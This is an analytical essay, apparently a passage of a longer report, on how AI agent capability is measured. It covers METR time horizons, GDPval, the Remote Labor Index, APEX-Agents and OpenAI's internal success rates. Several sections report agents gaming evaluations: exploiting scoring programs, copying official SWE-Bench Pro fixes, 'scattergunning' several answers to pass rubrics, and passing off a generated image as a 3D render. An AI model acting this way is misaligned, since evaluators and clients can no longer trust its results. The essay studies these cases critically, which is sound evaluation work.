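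How long a task takes a person also depends heavily on how well they know the project. When METR used real changes to its own software as tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times, but were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. METR therefore advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours.

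If this factor stays constant, it delays the forecasts but doesn't overturn them. A factor of 5 is 2.3 doublings and a factor of 18 is 4.2, so at four months per doubling, models would reach a given length of the maintainers' work 9 to 17 months later than the headline trend suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam uses companies' internal data to argue that models are improving more slowly on real work than on tests. If he is right, the delay would keep growing.

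### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

The original set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the enlarged set had 31. Long tasks are expensive to add because METR needs people to do them. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the speedrun, three attempts at a 160-hour task would cost $72,000, and some of the attempts might fail. The tasks added in November address the shortage, but estimated times can't fully replace successful human attempts.

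Witkin also considers the sample of people too small and biased. Kwa and colleagues obtained 558 attempts at their longer tasks, of which 286 succeeded, and they based each task's length on the successful attempts alone. If mostly the fastest people finish, the measured length is shorter than the time a typical professional would need, which makes the models' time horizons too short.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, measured how much errors in the human times affect the results. Accounting for failed human attempts lengthened the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the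 analysis. This makes sense because doubling all the human times would double every horizon and leave the growth rate from one model to the next unchanged.

That protection fails if the error depends on the length of the task. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the doubling time could be wrong. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

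Another objection, from *How to game the METR plot*, is that the steady exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic fit, and that one can estimate a model's horizon from its average score alone. The objection has some merit because when task lengths range from seconds to days, solving a few more tasks multiplies the horizon instead of adding a fixed number of minutes. But no choice of curve can produce growth if new models don't solve more tasks, so the objection weakens claims about the pace of progress more than the claim that progress has continued.

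The measure also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, finds that human time is a good guide to difficulty overall, but the relationship has a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

### Horizons outside software

Marcus also points out that a 16-hour horizon in software doesn't mean that a model can do most things people do in 16 hours. His example is watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly. METR agrees that horizons vary greatly between fields, and its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates them for some fields other than software.

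Horizons for science questions, competition mathematics and competitive programming were similar to those for software, between 50 and more than 200 minutes, and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. If horizons double every four months, screen-based work is roughly two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, by about 0.6 doublings a year. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

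This is good evidence that the trend extends beyond software, but it doesn't show that the trend holds where results are hard to check. Mathematics problems have answer keys, and the computer tasks have automatic tests. None of the fields involved work like designing a new AI evaluation, the task on which models did poorly in November.

### How to count cheating

Agents sometimes pass a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR searches for such attempts by hand, with keywords, and with language models, and several people review the suspicious ones before deciding the score.

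How METR counts cheating can greatly change a model's time horizon. Suppose an agent attempts a group of 16-hour tasks and succeeds honestly 40% of the time, cheats 20% of the time and fails 40% of the time. Its success rate is 40% if METR counts cheating as failure, 50% if it excludes those attempts and 60% if it counts them as successes. If the agent's success rate fell with task length as slowly as Claude Opus 4.5's, the same behaviour would give 50% horizons of about 8, 16 and 32 hours, respectively.

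Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer, who doesn't get the work done when an agent cheats. But it may underestimate what the agent can do, because an agent that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without one. Claude Opus 4.8 apparently could have done so on most of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks where it copied the official fix. METR would have to close the loopholes and run the agent again to find out how long a task it can finish without cheating.

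## Professional work set as a test

METR's time horizons mostly describe software work, so they are of limited use to an insurer or a law firm. Since 2025 several groups have built tests from the work of other professions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared three of them in February 2026, when the best score was 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. All three use tasks that professionals do for pay, so the differences in score must come mostly from which tasks the designers chose and what they counted as success.

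### GDPval: which of two pieces of work an expert prefers

OpenAI designed *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to cover as much computer-based work as possible. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, chosen because they pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of digital work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from their own jobs, of which 220 are public.

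Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the finished product the expert made. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a price spreadsheet and look up the World Health Organization standards it must meet. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. A few long tasks probably account for much of that average, since *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median of 2.34 hours for the public tasks.

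Another expert in the same occupation grades each task by comparing the model's work with the human's, without being told which is which, and either picks the better one or calls a tie. Each comparison takes more than an hour. For the first results, each model did every public task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the comparisons.

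The experts' preferences reflected appearance as well as correctness. Opus 4.1 was strongest on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its files for formatting errors before submitting them, its win rate rose by five percentage points. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

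By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of comparisons and tied another 14%, which together make up the 74% that Brand and Burnham report. Later results come from Artificial Analysis, which runs the public tasks in its own harness, has a language model compare the products, and ranks models by Elo rating. GPT-5.4 led its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* in March with 1667 points, and by June Claude Opus 4.8 led with 1890. If the scale stayed fixed in between, Opus 4.8 would win almost four out of five comparisons with GPT-5.4. But these ratings compare models only with each other, so they don't show how often a model now matches a professional.

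### The Remote Labor Index: whether a client would accept the work

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes from Scale AI, a data company, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought or got permission to use work that people, mostly freelancers on the platform Upwork, had already done, instead of asking experts to write tasks. The 240 projects include 3D models, architectural drawings, animations, music and data analysis. The freelancers took 28.9 hours per project on average, with a median of 11.5, and half of the projects cost $200 or less.

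The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows what three agents produced for one project. The client provides a scanned property plan, site photographs and measurements, and wants a clean floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts, and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Each agent works from the same material as the freelancer and hands in a folder of files.

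Three evaluators each compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and judge whether the agent's work satisfies the brief equally well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides. The group first tried detailed rubrics, but a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional.

GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom, but made it with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. Claude Fable 5 drew the most accurate floor plan of the three agents, but the Center for AI Safety says a client wouldn't accept its work as finished either.

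An evaluator can catch GPT-5.5's substitution only by opening the 3D file and inspecting it, which current models do poorly. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its results matched human verdicts on older models. But it accepted far too many of the new models' projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so an automated judge may be good enough for comparing models but not for estimating how much work they can take over.

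In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent was Manus, a commercial product. It completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%, and those six made up 1.2% of the total price. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

In July 2026 Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Some of that improvement came from giving the agents more time and better tools. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project,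 compared with $50 for the other two.

More time and software alone don't seem to explain the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time limit and more software than the first agents, but scored only about 4%. Nobody has run an older model with the critic and the larger budget, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from better training.

### APEX-Agents: every criterion or nothing

The training-data company Mercor published *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) in January. To build the test, teams of former bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers spent five to ten days on each of 33 simulated projects, with one person playing the client. The emails, spreadsheets and drafts they produced became the setting for 480 tasks. An agent has to find what it needs among 166 files on average, and it can't search the web. Experts estimated that a task takes a professional one to two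 hours.

One of the shortest tasks is to calculate the price-to-earnings ratio of the company with the stock symbol KVUE, to two decimal places. The agent has to take the share price implied by a valuation spreadsheet and divide it by the diluted earnings per share in a particular set of annual accounts. Suppose the price is $21.60 and the earnings are $0.54. The rubric for such a task may contain a single criterion, that the answer is 40.00. A language model checks the agent's reply against the rubric, and the agent passes if the number is right. An agent that mistakenly uses basic earnings of $0.55 gets 39.27 and fails, even if it found both files and divided correctly.

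The rubrics average about four criteria, and an answer has to meet all of them to pass. At launch, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the time. It met 39.5% of the criteria on average, which means many of its failed answers were partly right.

All-or-nothing grading had a loophole. The rubrics checked only whether the right answer was present, so an agent could pass by giving several answers, such as "40.00, or 39.27 on basic earnings". Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call this "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, and found in July 2026 that models were raising their scores by doing it. In September Mercor replaced the test with a version that has a revised set of 240 tasks, a grading model that gives such answers no credit, and an explicit warning to the agents.

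The best score on the original tasks had reached 49.6% in mid-2026, when Mercor tested Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Fable 5.1 led the revised test in September with 68.6%, and Mercor's *APEX newsletter* reports a score of 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon in October. Mercor's revisions included adding missing information to the tasks, which Bennett and colleagues say raised scores overall, so the rise from 24% to 82% is partly the result of a change in the test. The 14-point gain from September to October is more informative because both scores come from the revised version.

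### Why the same model gets such different scores

GPT-5.2 took all three tests, though at different settings for how long it reasoned:

| Test | First best score | Best in February 2026 | Latest best score | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, wins or ties | 47.6% | 74% | 74% (February) | 71% |
| APEX-Agents, one attempt | 24.0% | 30% | 82.4% (October, revised test) | 23.0% |
| Remote Labor Index, work accepted | 2.5% | 4.2% | 15.8% (July) | 2.5% |

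Task length can't explain the pattern. GDPval tasks take people seven hours on average and APEX-Agents tasks take two, yet GPT-5.2 scored three times as high on GDPval. Within the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that agents were, if anything, slightly more successful on projects that had taken people longer. Models can finish in minutes some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. A time horizon fitted to these results would therefore mean very little.

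Part of the difference comes from how much the agent has to find out for itself. A GDPval request contains the full context and only the relevant files, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. In APEX-Agents, the same kind of information may be in an old email. Bennett and colleagues report that Kimi K3 searched the project's messages in only about 15% of runs, although it was told in its instructions that they might contain useful information. Its pass rate was much higher in those runs.

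GPT-5's results on two Mercor tests give a rough idea of how much this matters. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier test, which measures professional reasoning without tools. GPT-5 scored 67.0% on that test but met only 32.9% of the criteria on APEX-Agents. The earlier test also covered medicine and used different tasks, so the search for information can't explain the whole gap, but GPT-5 clearly had more professional knowledge than its APEX-Agents score suggests.

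RLI briefs also include the necessary files, but no brief can list everything that makes an animation look professional. The products RLI asks for are also much larger. About 88% of the original APEX-Agents tasks ask only for a written reply, and a typical GDPval product is a document or a spreadsheet. An RLI project may need a drawing, a 3D model and a set of pictures that all show the same room, and a serious mistake in any one can make a client reject the whole project. Models are also generally weaker at visual work than at text.

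GDPval and RLI also set different standards for success. A model can get full credit on GDPval for a report that no client or employer would use, if the expert prefers it because the human's report has a worse flaw. RLI evaluators also compare the model's work with a person's, but the model's work has to be good enough for a client to accept. Brand and Burnham point out that OpenAI hasn't explained what it does, if anything, to make GDPval's graders think like paying customers instead of judging by superficial features.

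Allowing more attempts can nearly double a score. GPT-5.2 passed 40.0% of APEX-Agents tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 11.0% on all eight (pass^8). The RLI counts one submission per project, though the critic now lets agents revise it first.

Finally, Mercor's experts could try their tasks on leading models while writing them and make the tasks harder, whereas OpenAI wanted tasks that were representative of each occupation. A low first score on APEX-Agents was therefore partly a result of how the tasks were written, and doesn't mean that models could do only a quarter of a banker's ordinary work.

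### Newer and more specialised tests

Agents' Last Exam, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley with a partner foundation, covers more industries than APEX-Agents and doesn't rely on a language model for grading. Instead, a program compares each result with a hidden reference. Version 1.1 has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries. The tasks include laying out a circuit board, finding variants in a genome and calculating legal fees from a billing register.

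Gemini 4 Carbon led Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* in November 2026, completing 45.9% of the tasks and averaging 77.4% with partial credit. Gemini 4 Argon completed 40.2%, about half its score on Mercor's APEX-Agents, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 43.4%, compared with 73.5% on APEX-Agents. A high score on APEX-Agents evidently doesn't mean that a model can complete most professional tasks that a program can check.

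The same page lists MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 expert-written tasks that involve building financial models in spreadsheets. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 15.8% of the tasks in OpenAI's programming tool Codex but only half as many, 7.9%, in ChatGPT. Investment banking tasks on APEX-Agents often require an agent to update an existing financial model and report one number. Building a whole workbook gives the agent many more chances to make a mistake.

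These low scores are not evidence of a slowdown, because scores on a new test usually start low, as they did on APEX-Agents ten months earlier. Agents' Last Exam is also biased towards tasks with checkable results, which its designers needed, so it contains little of the judgement work where reinforcement learning is least effective.

### Whether the gains reached every occupation

The rise in the best GDPval score from 47.6% to 74% is too large to have come from a few occupations. If every occupation had started at 47.6%, and those that improved had all reached 100%, about half of the 44 would have had to improve. Few are likely to have reached 100%, so the true number is probably larger. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, also describes gains on GDPval as broad across occupations.

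It is much harder to say which occupations improved most. The public set has only five tasks for each, so one changed verdict moves an occupation's score by 20 points. The type of product also varies by occupation. In the first results, GPT-5 did better on tasks that required only text, and Claude did better on those with PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. A new model that is good at layout could therefore raise scores much more in some occupations than in others.

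A much larger study gives stronger evidence of breadth. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, who judged AI performance on more than 6,000 tasks based on O*NET. They found little evidence of "crashing waves", or sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks, and concluded that most progress is a "rising tide" of gradual gains on many tasks at once. However, they included only text tasks that a language model could plausibly do, which leaves out much of the work in the RLI.

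The first successes on the RLI were mainly in audio, image generation, report writing and data visualisation. The July examples also show clear improvement in jewellery design, animation and floor plans, though the agents' work in these areas still wasn't good enough. The quality of the work has therefore improved in more areas than the success rate suggests. But Fable 5 succeeded 38 times, an average of fewer than two per category of work, which is too few to tell whether agents can now do some work in most categories or a lot of it in only a few.

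APEX-Agents covers only three jobs, and models have improved at all of them. The best initial scores were 27.3% in investment banking, 25.9% in law and 22.7% in consulting. In early September, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* listed 55.7% in banking, 67.9% in law and 67.3% in consulting. Banking's apparent fall from first place to last may come from the scoring. The newer figures are probably the average share of criteria met, which Mercor calls its main measure for ranking, and banking tasks have fewer criteria, so agents get less partial credit on them.

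Broad gains may come from training models for each occupation separately rather than from transfer, and companies now sell the material for such training. Mercor offers more than 50,000 tasks in over 30 fields, written by the same network of experts that supplied its test. A better test of transfer would use occupations that developers had no particular reason to train for. *Joules-to-GDP* introduces 83 tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval doesn't cover, with a median length of four hours and six reference files per task, compared with one in GDPval. These tasks will become less useful for testing transfer once developers train on similar ones.

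### Training for the tests and selling the results

Training on tasks like those in APEX-Agents can quickly raise a model's score on the test. According to a Mercor post republished by Backlist (2026), the company Trajectory Labs used APEX-Agents to train the open model GPT-OSS-120B, raising the model's pass rate from 5% to 25%. The investment research firm Sacra reports that a model trained on nearly 2,000 of Mercor's cases took first place in the law section, with 26.6%. In Robinson's experiment, training on Mercor's data also produced gains outside the trained fields, so such training can improve more than performance on one test.

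The more closely a buyer's work resembles the test, the more a score gain from targeted training counts as real progress. If the model learned only to find clauses in messy folders, a law firm that does that work still benefits, but the score would mislead someone using it to forecast the automation of accounting or architecture.

Leaked answers are also a risk. Vidgen and colleagues published all 480 original tasks with their rubrics and model answers. Mercor found that Opus 5.5 scored 83.5% on the original version of a public test of command-line work but 47.5% on Mercor's extended version, though harder tasks may account for some of the drop.

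Mercor can profit from low scores, which give developers a reason to buy its training data, and from high scores by customers' models, which advertise that data. OpenAI benefits when employers believe that models match professionals, and it promotes Astra as a leader in professional work. Still, a competitor's model ranked first in the initial GDPval results, and Mercor removed or withheld scores when it discovered scattergunning. The Center for AI Safety doesn't sell models, but its partner Scale AI sells data to companies that do.

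The RLI is the hardest of the three to train for directly, because 230 of its 240 projects are private. However, a developer could buy 10,000 similar projects for about $410,000, based on the average of $41 that Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers for each piece of old work. Grading a model's attempts would be harder, because the automated judge that would make grading affordable accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did.

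## Results in real work

People who use agents at work often describe a task in a sentence or two and then have to use whatever comes back, whereas test designers choose the tasks and decide in advance how to grade them. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish data on how well agents work for their own researchers, and other studies have followed agents' work until someone accepts, rejects or releases it.

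### Success rates at OpenAI

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often coding agents complete tasks for its research staff without any human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both the hours and the success rates are estimates. Nobody timed people on these tasks, and OpenAI said in its September report that it had used an AI agent to classify researchers' sessions by outcome. The results covered only tasks whose outcome the company could establish. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated its method for November, so the September and November results don't form one series. The November rates also count only unaided successes, whereas in September over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour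 tasks had needed a person to step in at least once.

Leaving out unclear cases can change the reported success rate a great deal. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, and the classifier can determine the outcome of 60, of which 28 succeeded. The reported rate is 47%, but the rate for all 100 tasks could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. Outcomes are also more likely to be clear when a program can check the result, so the reported rate probably reflects those tasks more than tasks that require judgement.

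OpenAI also estimated success rates for different kinds of work between August and October. Some of the rates in this table come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
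|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Some of these categories are broad and may include the narrower ones. The differences may also partly reflect task length, because answering a question usually takes less time than building an environment. Even so, the lowest rate is, surprisingly, for writing code, which developers have trained models to do more intensively than almost anything else. Good scores on programming tests evidently don't guarantee success on every kind of programming.

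### How the mix of tasks changes the average

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2* (2026) points out that OpenAI's researchers changed what they delegated between March and October. The success rate could have risen because the agents got better, because people got better at choosing tasks for them, or both.

Here is an invented example with only two kinds of task:

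| | Share of easy tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 80% | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| October, same agent | 40% | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| October, better agent | 40% | 80% | 35% | 53% |

In the second row, the agent is as good as before, but its overall success rate falls by 20 points because people trust it with harder work. In the third row, the agent has improved at both kinds of task, but the overall rate has still fallen. The mix of tasks can also exaggerate progress. If researchers learned to avoid delegating hard tasks, so that 95% of what they delegated was easy, the March agent's overall rate would rise from 60% to 67.5% without any improvement in the agent.

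OpenAI partly addresses this problem by separating tasks by length, but a three-hour monitoring job is still easier for an agent than three hours of work on serving code. If agents always succeeded on 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, the share of easy tasks in the two-to-four-hour group would have to rise from 22% to 60% to explain the whole increase in the success rate from 23% to 46%. That would be a very large change in seven months, so the agents have probably improved, but a smaller shift toward easy tasks could explain some of the increase.

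There is evidence of shifts in both directions. OpenAI's September report says that technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work the agents do best, had grown notably since January. But it also says researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found a similar change outside the company among users of OpenAI's Codex. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who had submitted at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold.

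OpenAI could largely remove the effect by calculating October's average with March's mix of tasks, as statisticians do when they adjust for age to compare death rates between countries. It could also give the newest agent a random sample of the tasks from March.

### Why researchers use agents that often fail

OpenAI's researchers are using agents more, despite a success rate of 46%. At the prices OpenAI charges developers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computation a day in October, 62% more than in September. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), each researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024.

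These figures measure use and opinion, and employees of the company that makes the agents aren't neutral judges. Even an unreliable agent can be worth using heavily if its work is quick to check. If a researcher delegates ten three-hour tasks and the agent completes 4.6 of them on average, the researcher saves 13.8 hours of work. Checking all ten, at half an hour each, takes 5 hours.

TechRadar reports that checking AI output is a burden because work that looks finished may contain mistakes that take considerable effort to correct. However, researchers can now try experimental tools in one day instead of several.

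The researchers still consider themselves better at choosing which ideas to test. They credited people with the main ideas they named behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. According to Infobae, one said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are recollections from a small number of interviews, but they suggest that agents have begun to contribute to at least one kind of judgement task.

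### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

Three days after OpenAI published its study, Naam argued that such data contradicts the best-known forecasts. He estimated the length of task at which agents inside OpenAI and Google succeed 80% of the time, and compared it with the length expected from METR's time horizons. For newer models, he calculated the expected length by converting their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into time horizons.

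This gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he used the ECI scores of the models the companies were actually running, the expected horizons were still 33 and 41 times too long. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

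Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but says that some components are becoming automated while people remain involved.

We can roughly check Naam's estimate for OpenAI by putting the company's published rates into the formula that METR uses. If the tasks in the two groups take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints), the curves that pass through the March and October rates give these horizons:

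| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes. His claim of slow growth also holds at 80%, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, similar to the pace in METR's tests. The agents became much better at long tasks they used to fail, but by this calculation the tasks they could do reliably hardly got longer.

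The 80% figures are less certain. Neither group of tasks had a success rate near 80%, so the formula extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of about a quarter of an hour. Errors in the estimated task lengths also distort the result. If some half-hour tasks end up in the four-to-eight-hour group and some long tasks end up among the short ones, success appears to fall more slowly with length than it does. Extending that flatter curve to shorter tasks makes the 80% horizon too short.

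### Three objections to the comparison

One of the three objections Naam answers is that the ECI may be the wrong index for predicting time horizons. Using it does add uncertainty, because it covers many tests that have little to do with software. But if a typical year of progress multiplies task length by about 7.6, as found earlier, a 33-fold error would mean that the index put OpenAI's models 1.7 years ahead of their true position, which is hard to believe.

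A better version of this objection is that converting a 50% horizon to an 80% horizon based on other models can give an overestimate, even if the 50% horizon is right. This would happen for a model like Claude Opus 4.5, whose 80% horizon was unusually short compared with its 50% horizon.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best agents can do. METR found a speed-up at Anthropic that is some evidence for this. The Rundown AI reports it as 1.9 times the historical rate on clearly defined tasks, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate would be about 1.7 without the latest internal models.

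The best model's expected horizon is 133 times OpenAI's internal one, while the expected horizon for OpenAI's own models is 33 times the internal one. A lead for Anthropic could explain the factor of four between these two multiples, which is about eight months of progress. It can't explain the remaining factor of 33, because that comparison leaves out Anthropic's models.

Anthropic hasn't published the rates needed to do the same calculation for its own agents. Its best-known figure is that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The figure is a share of all work, weighted by human time, so it doesn't show how often Claude succeeds on the tasks people give it.

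The objection about impossible tasks is the strongest of the three. A researcher may ask an agent to recover data that no longer exists, or to make a wrong idea work. If a fifth of the delegated tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can't succeed more than 80% of the time. People have completed most of METR's tasks, so few of them are impossible.

The effect on OpenAI's October figures would depend heavily on the share of impossible tasks, assumed here to be the same in both groups:

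| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon on the remaining tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes |
| 20% | 44 minutes |
| 40% | 2.4 hours |
| 50% | 4.5 hours |

Given Naam's ratio of 33, the ECI predicts an 80% horizon of about six and a half hours for OpenAI's models. To explain the gap on their own, impossible tasks would therefore have to make up more than half of what researchers delegate. OpenAI could find out how common such tasks are by asking its researchers to attempt a random sample of the delegated tasks themselves.

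### Test tasks and delegated tasks

Another explanation is that the two data sets may measure different people's time. METR's time horizons correspond to how long a newcomer takes, and in METR's own projects newcomers needed 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who knows the project, 16 minutes of that person's work would take a newcomer 80 minutes to 4.8 hours.

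If a fifth of the tasks were also impossible, the 80% horizon would be between 3.6 and 13 hours of a newcomer's time, a range that includes the benchmark-based prediction of 6.5 hours. So METR's results and OpenAI's can both be right, but the calculation depends on assumptions that nobody has checked for OpenAI's tasks.

This would do more to justify the measurement than the forecasts. An employer who wants to replace an experienced employee has to compare the agent with that employee, not with a new contractor. A fixed conversion between newcomers' and insiders' time also can't explain why the gap at 80% success would keep growing.

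Test tasks also come with complete instructions, whereas a person who delegates a task at work may leave out something that colleagues already know. If the agent fails to guess it, its workplace success rate falls. But people also tend not to delegate work that they expect an agent to get wrong, which raises that rate. We therefore can't treat either the test rate or the workplace rate as the "true" one. The test rate is more useful for comparing models over time, and the workplace rate for deciding how much supervision current agents need.

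*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tests AI agents on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The agents have to gather context and use tools, and the staff judge the results by the standards they apply to human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65% of the available marks.

In an earlier attempt by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, the models of the time failed every task. The newer result suggests progress on real office work, but the two aren't directly comparable because the newer one used different tasks and gave partial credit. Earning 65% of the marks doesn't mean completing 65% of the tasks. A chart with the right data and an unreadable layout could earn most of the marks and still need a designer to fix it.

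### Work that passes the tests but isn't good enough

METR examined this difference in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a program, and merging it adds it to the official version. METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes that AI agents had written for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

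Maintainers don't always agree about which changes to accept. When METR had them review human changes that the projects had already merged, they accepted only about two-thirds. The estimate that half of the passing AI changes would fail review already accounts for this. Human contributors can normally respond to comments, but the agents had only one attempt, so some of their changes might have been acceptable after a revision. The AI changes also came from models released between 2024 and late 2025, and newer models may do better.

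Despite these limits, the study shows that a program's tests leave out much of what maintainers want. A change can fix the bug but break something else, or make the code harder for the next programmer to understand. Reinforcement learning that rewards only passing tests doesn't train a model to avoid these problems.

Research papers are even harder to judge automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers on AI. According to AI as Normal Technology, the agents had six days, thousands of dollars' worth of model use and additional computation. The researchers who wrote the two papers, and who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' work.

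The reviewers firmly rejected both papers. The agents had done the engineering and proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon abandoned these because of poor or artificial data. The agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When an AI reviewer pointed out weaknesses, they added caveats to their existing findings instead of trying something else. Both agents stopped with hours left, having spent less than half of their budget for model use, although their instructions encouraged them to use all of it.

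The questions came from unpublished work, so the agents couldn't have found the answers online or learned them in training. But the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate. Their main value is the detailed record of how the agents went wrong, which the team spent more than a hundred hours on.

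Mathematics is a more encouraging example because people can check a proof without sharing its author's taste. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts with results from an unreleased model. According to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three the next day after someone found a sign error that undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others that day and more later in the month. These are small fractions of the total, but readers had to examine the manuscripts to learn which were wrong.

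### Whether agents make people faster

How well a model does on tests doesn't determine whether it saves people time at work. METR studied the effect of AI tools on developers' work in a randomised trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools.

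The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%. This is a good reason to be cautious about surveys in which people estimate how much AI helps them, including OpenAI's poll of its researchers. We can learn little from the trial about today's agents, because it used models from early 2025 and developers who had worked on their projects for years.

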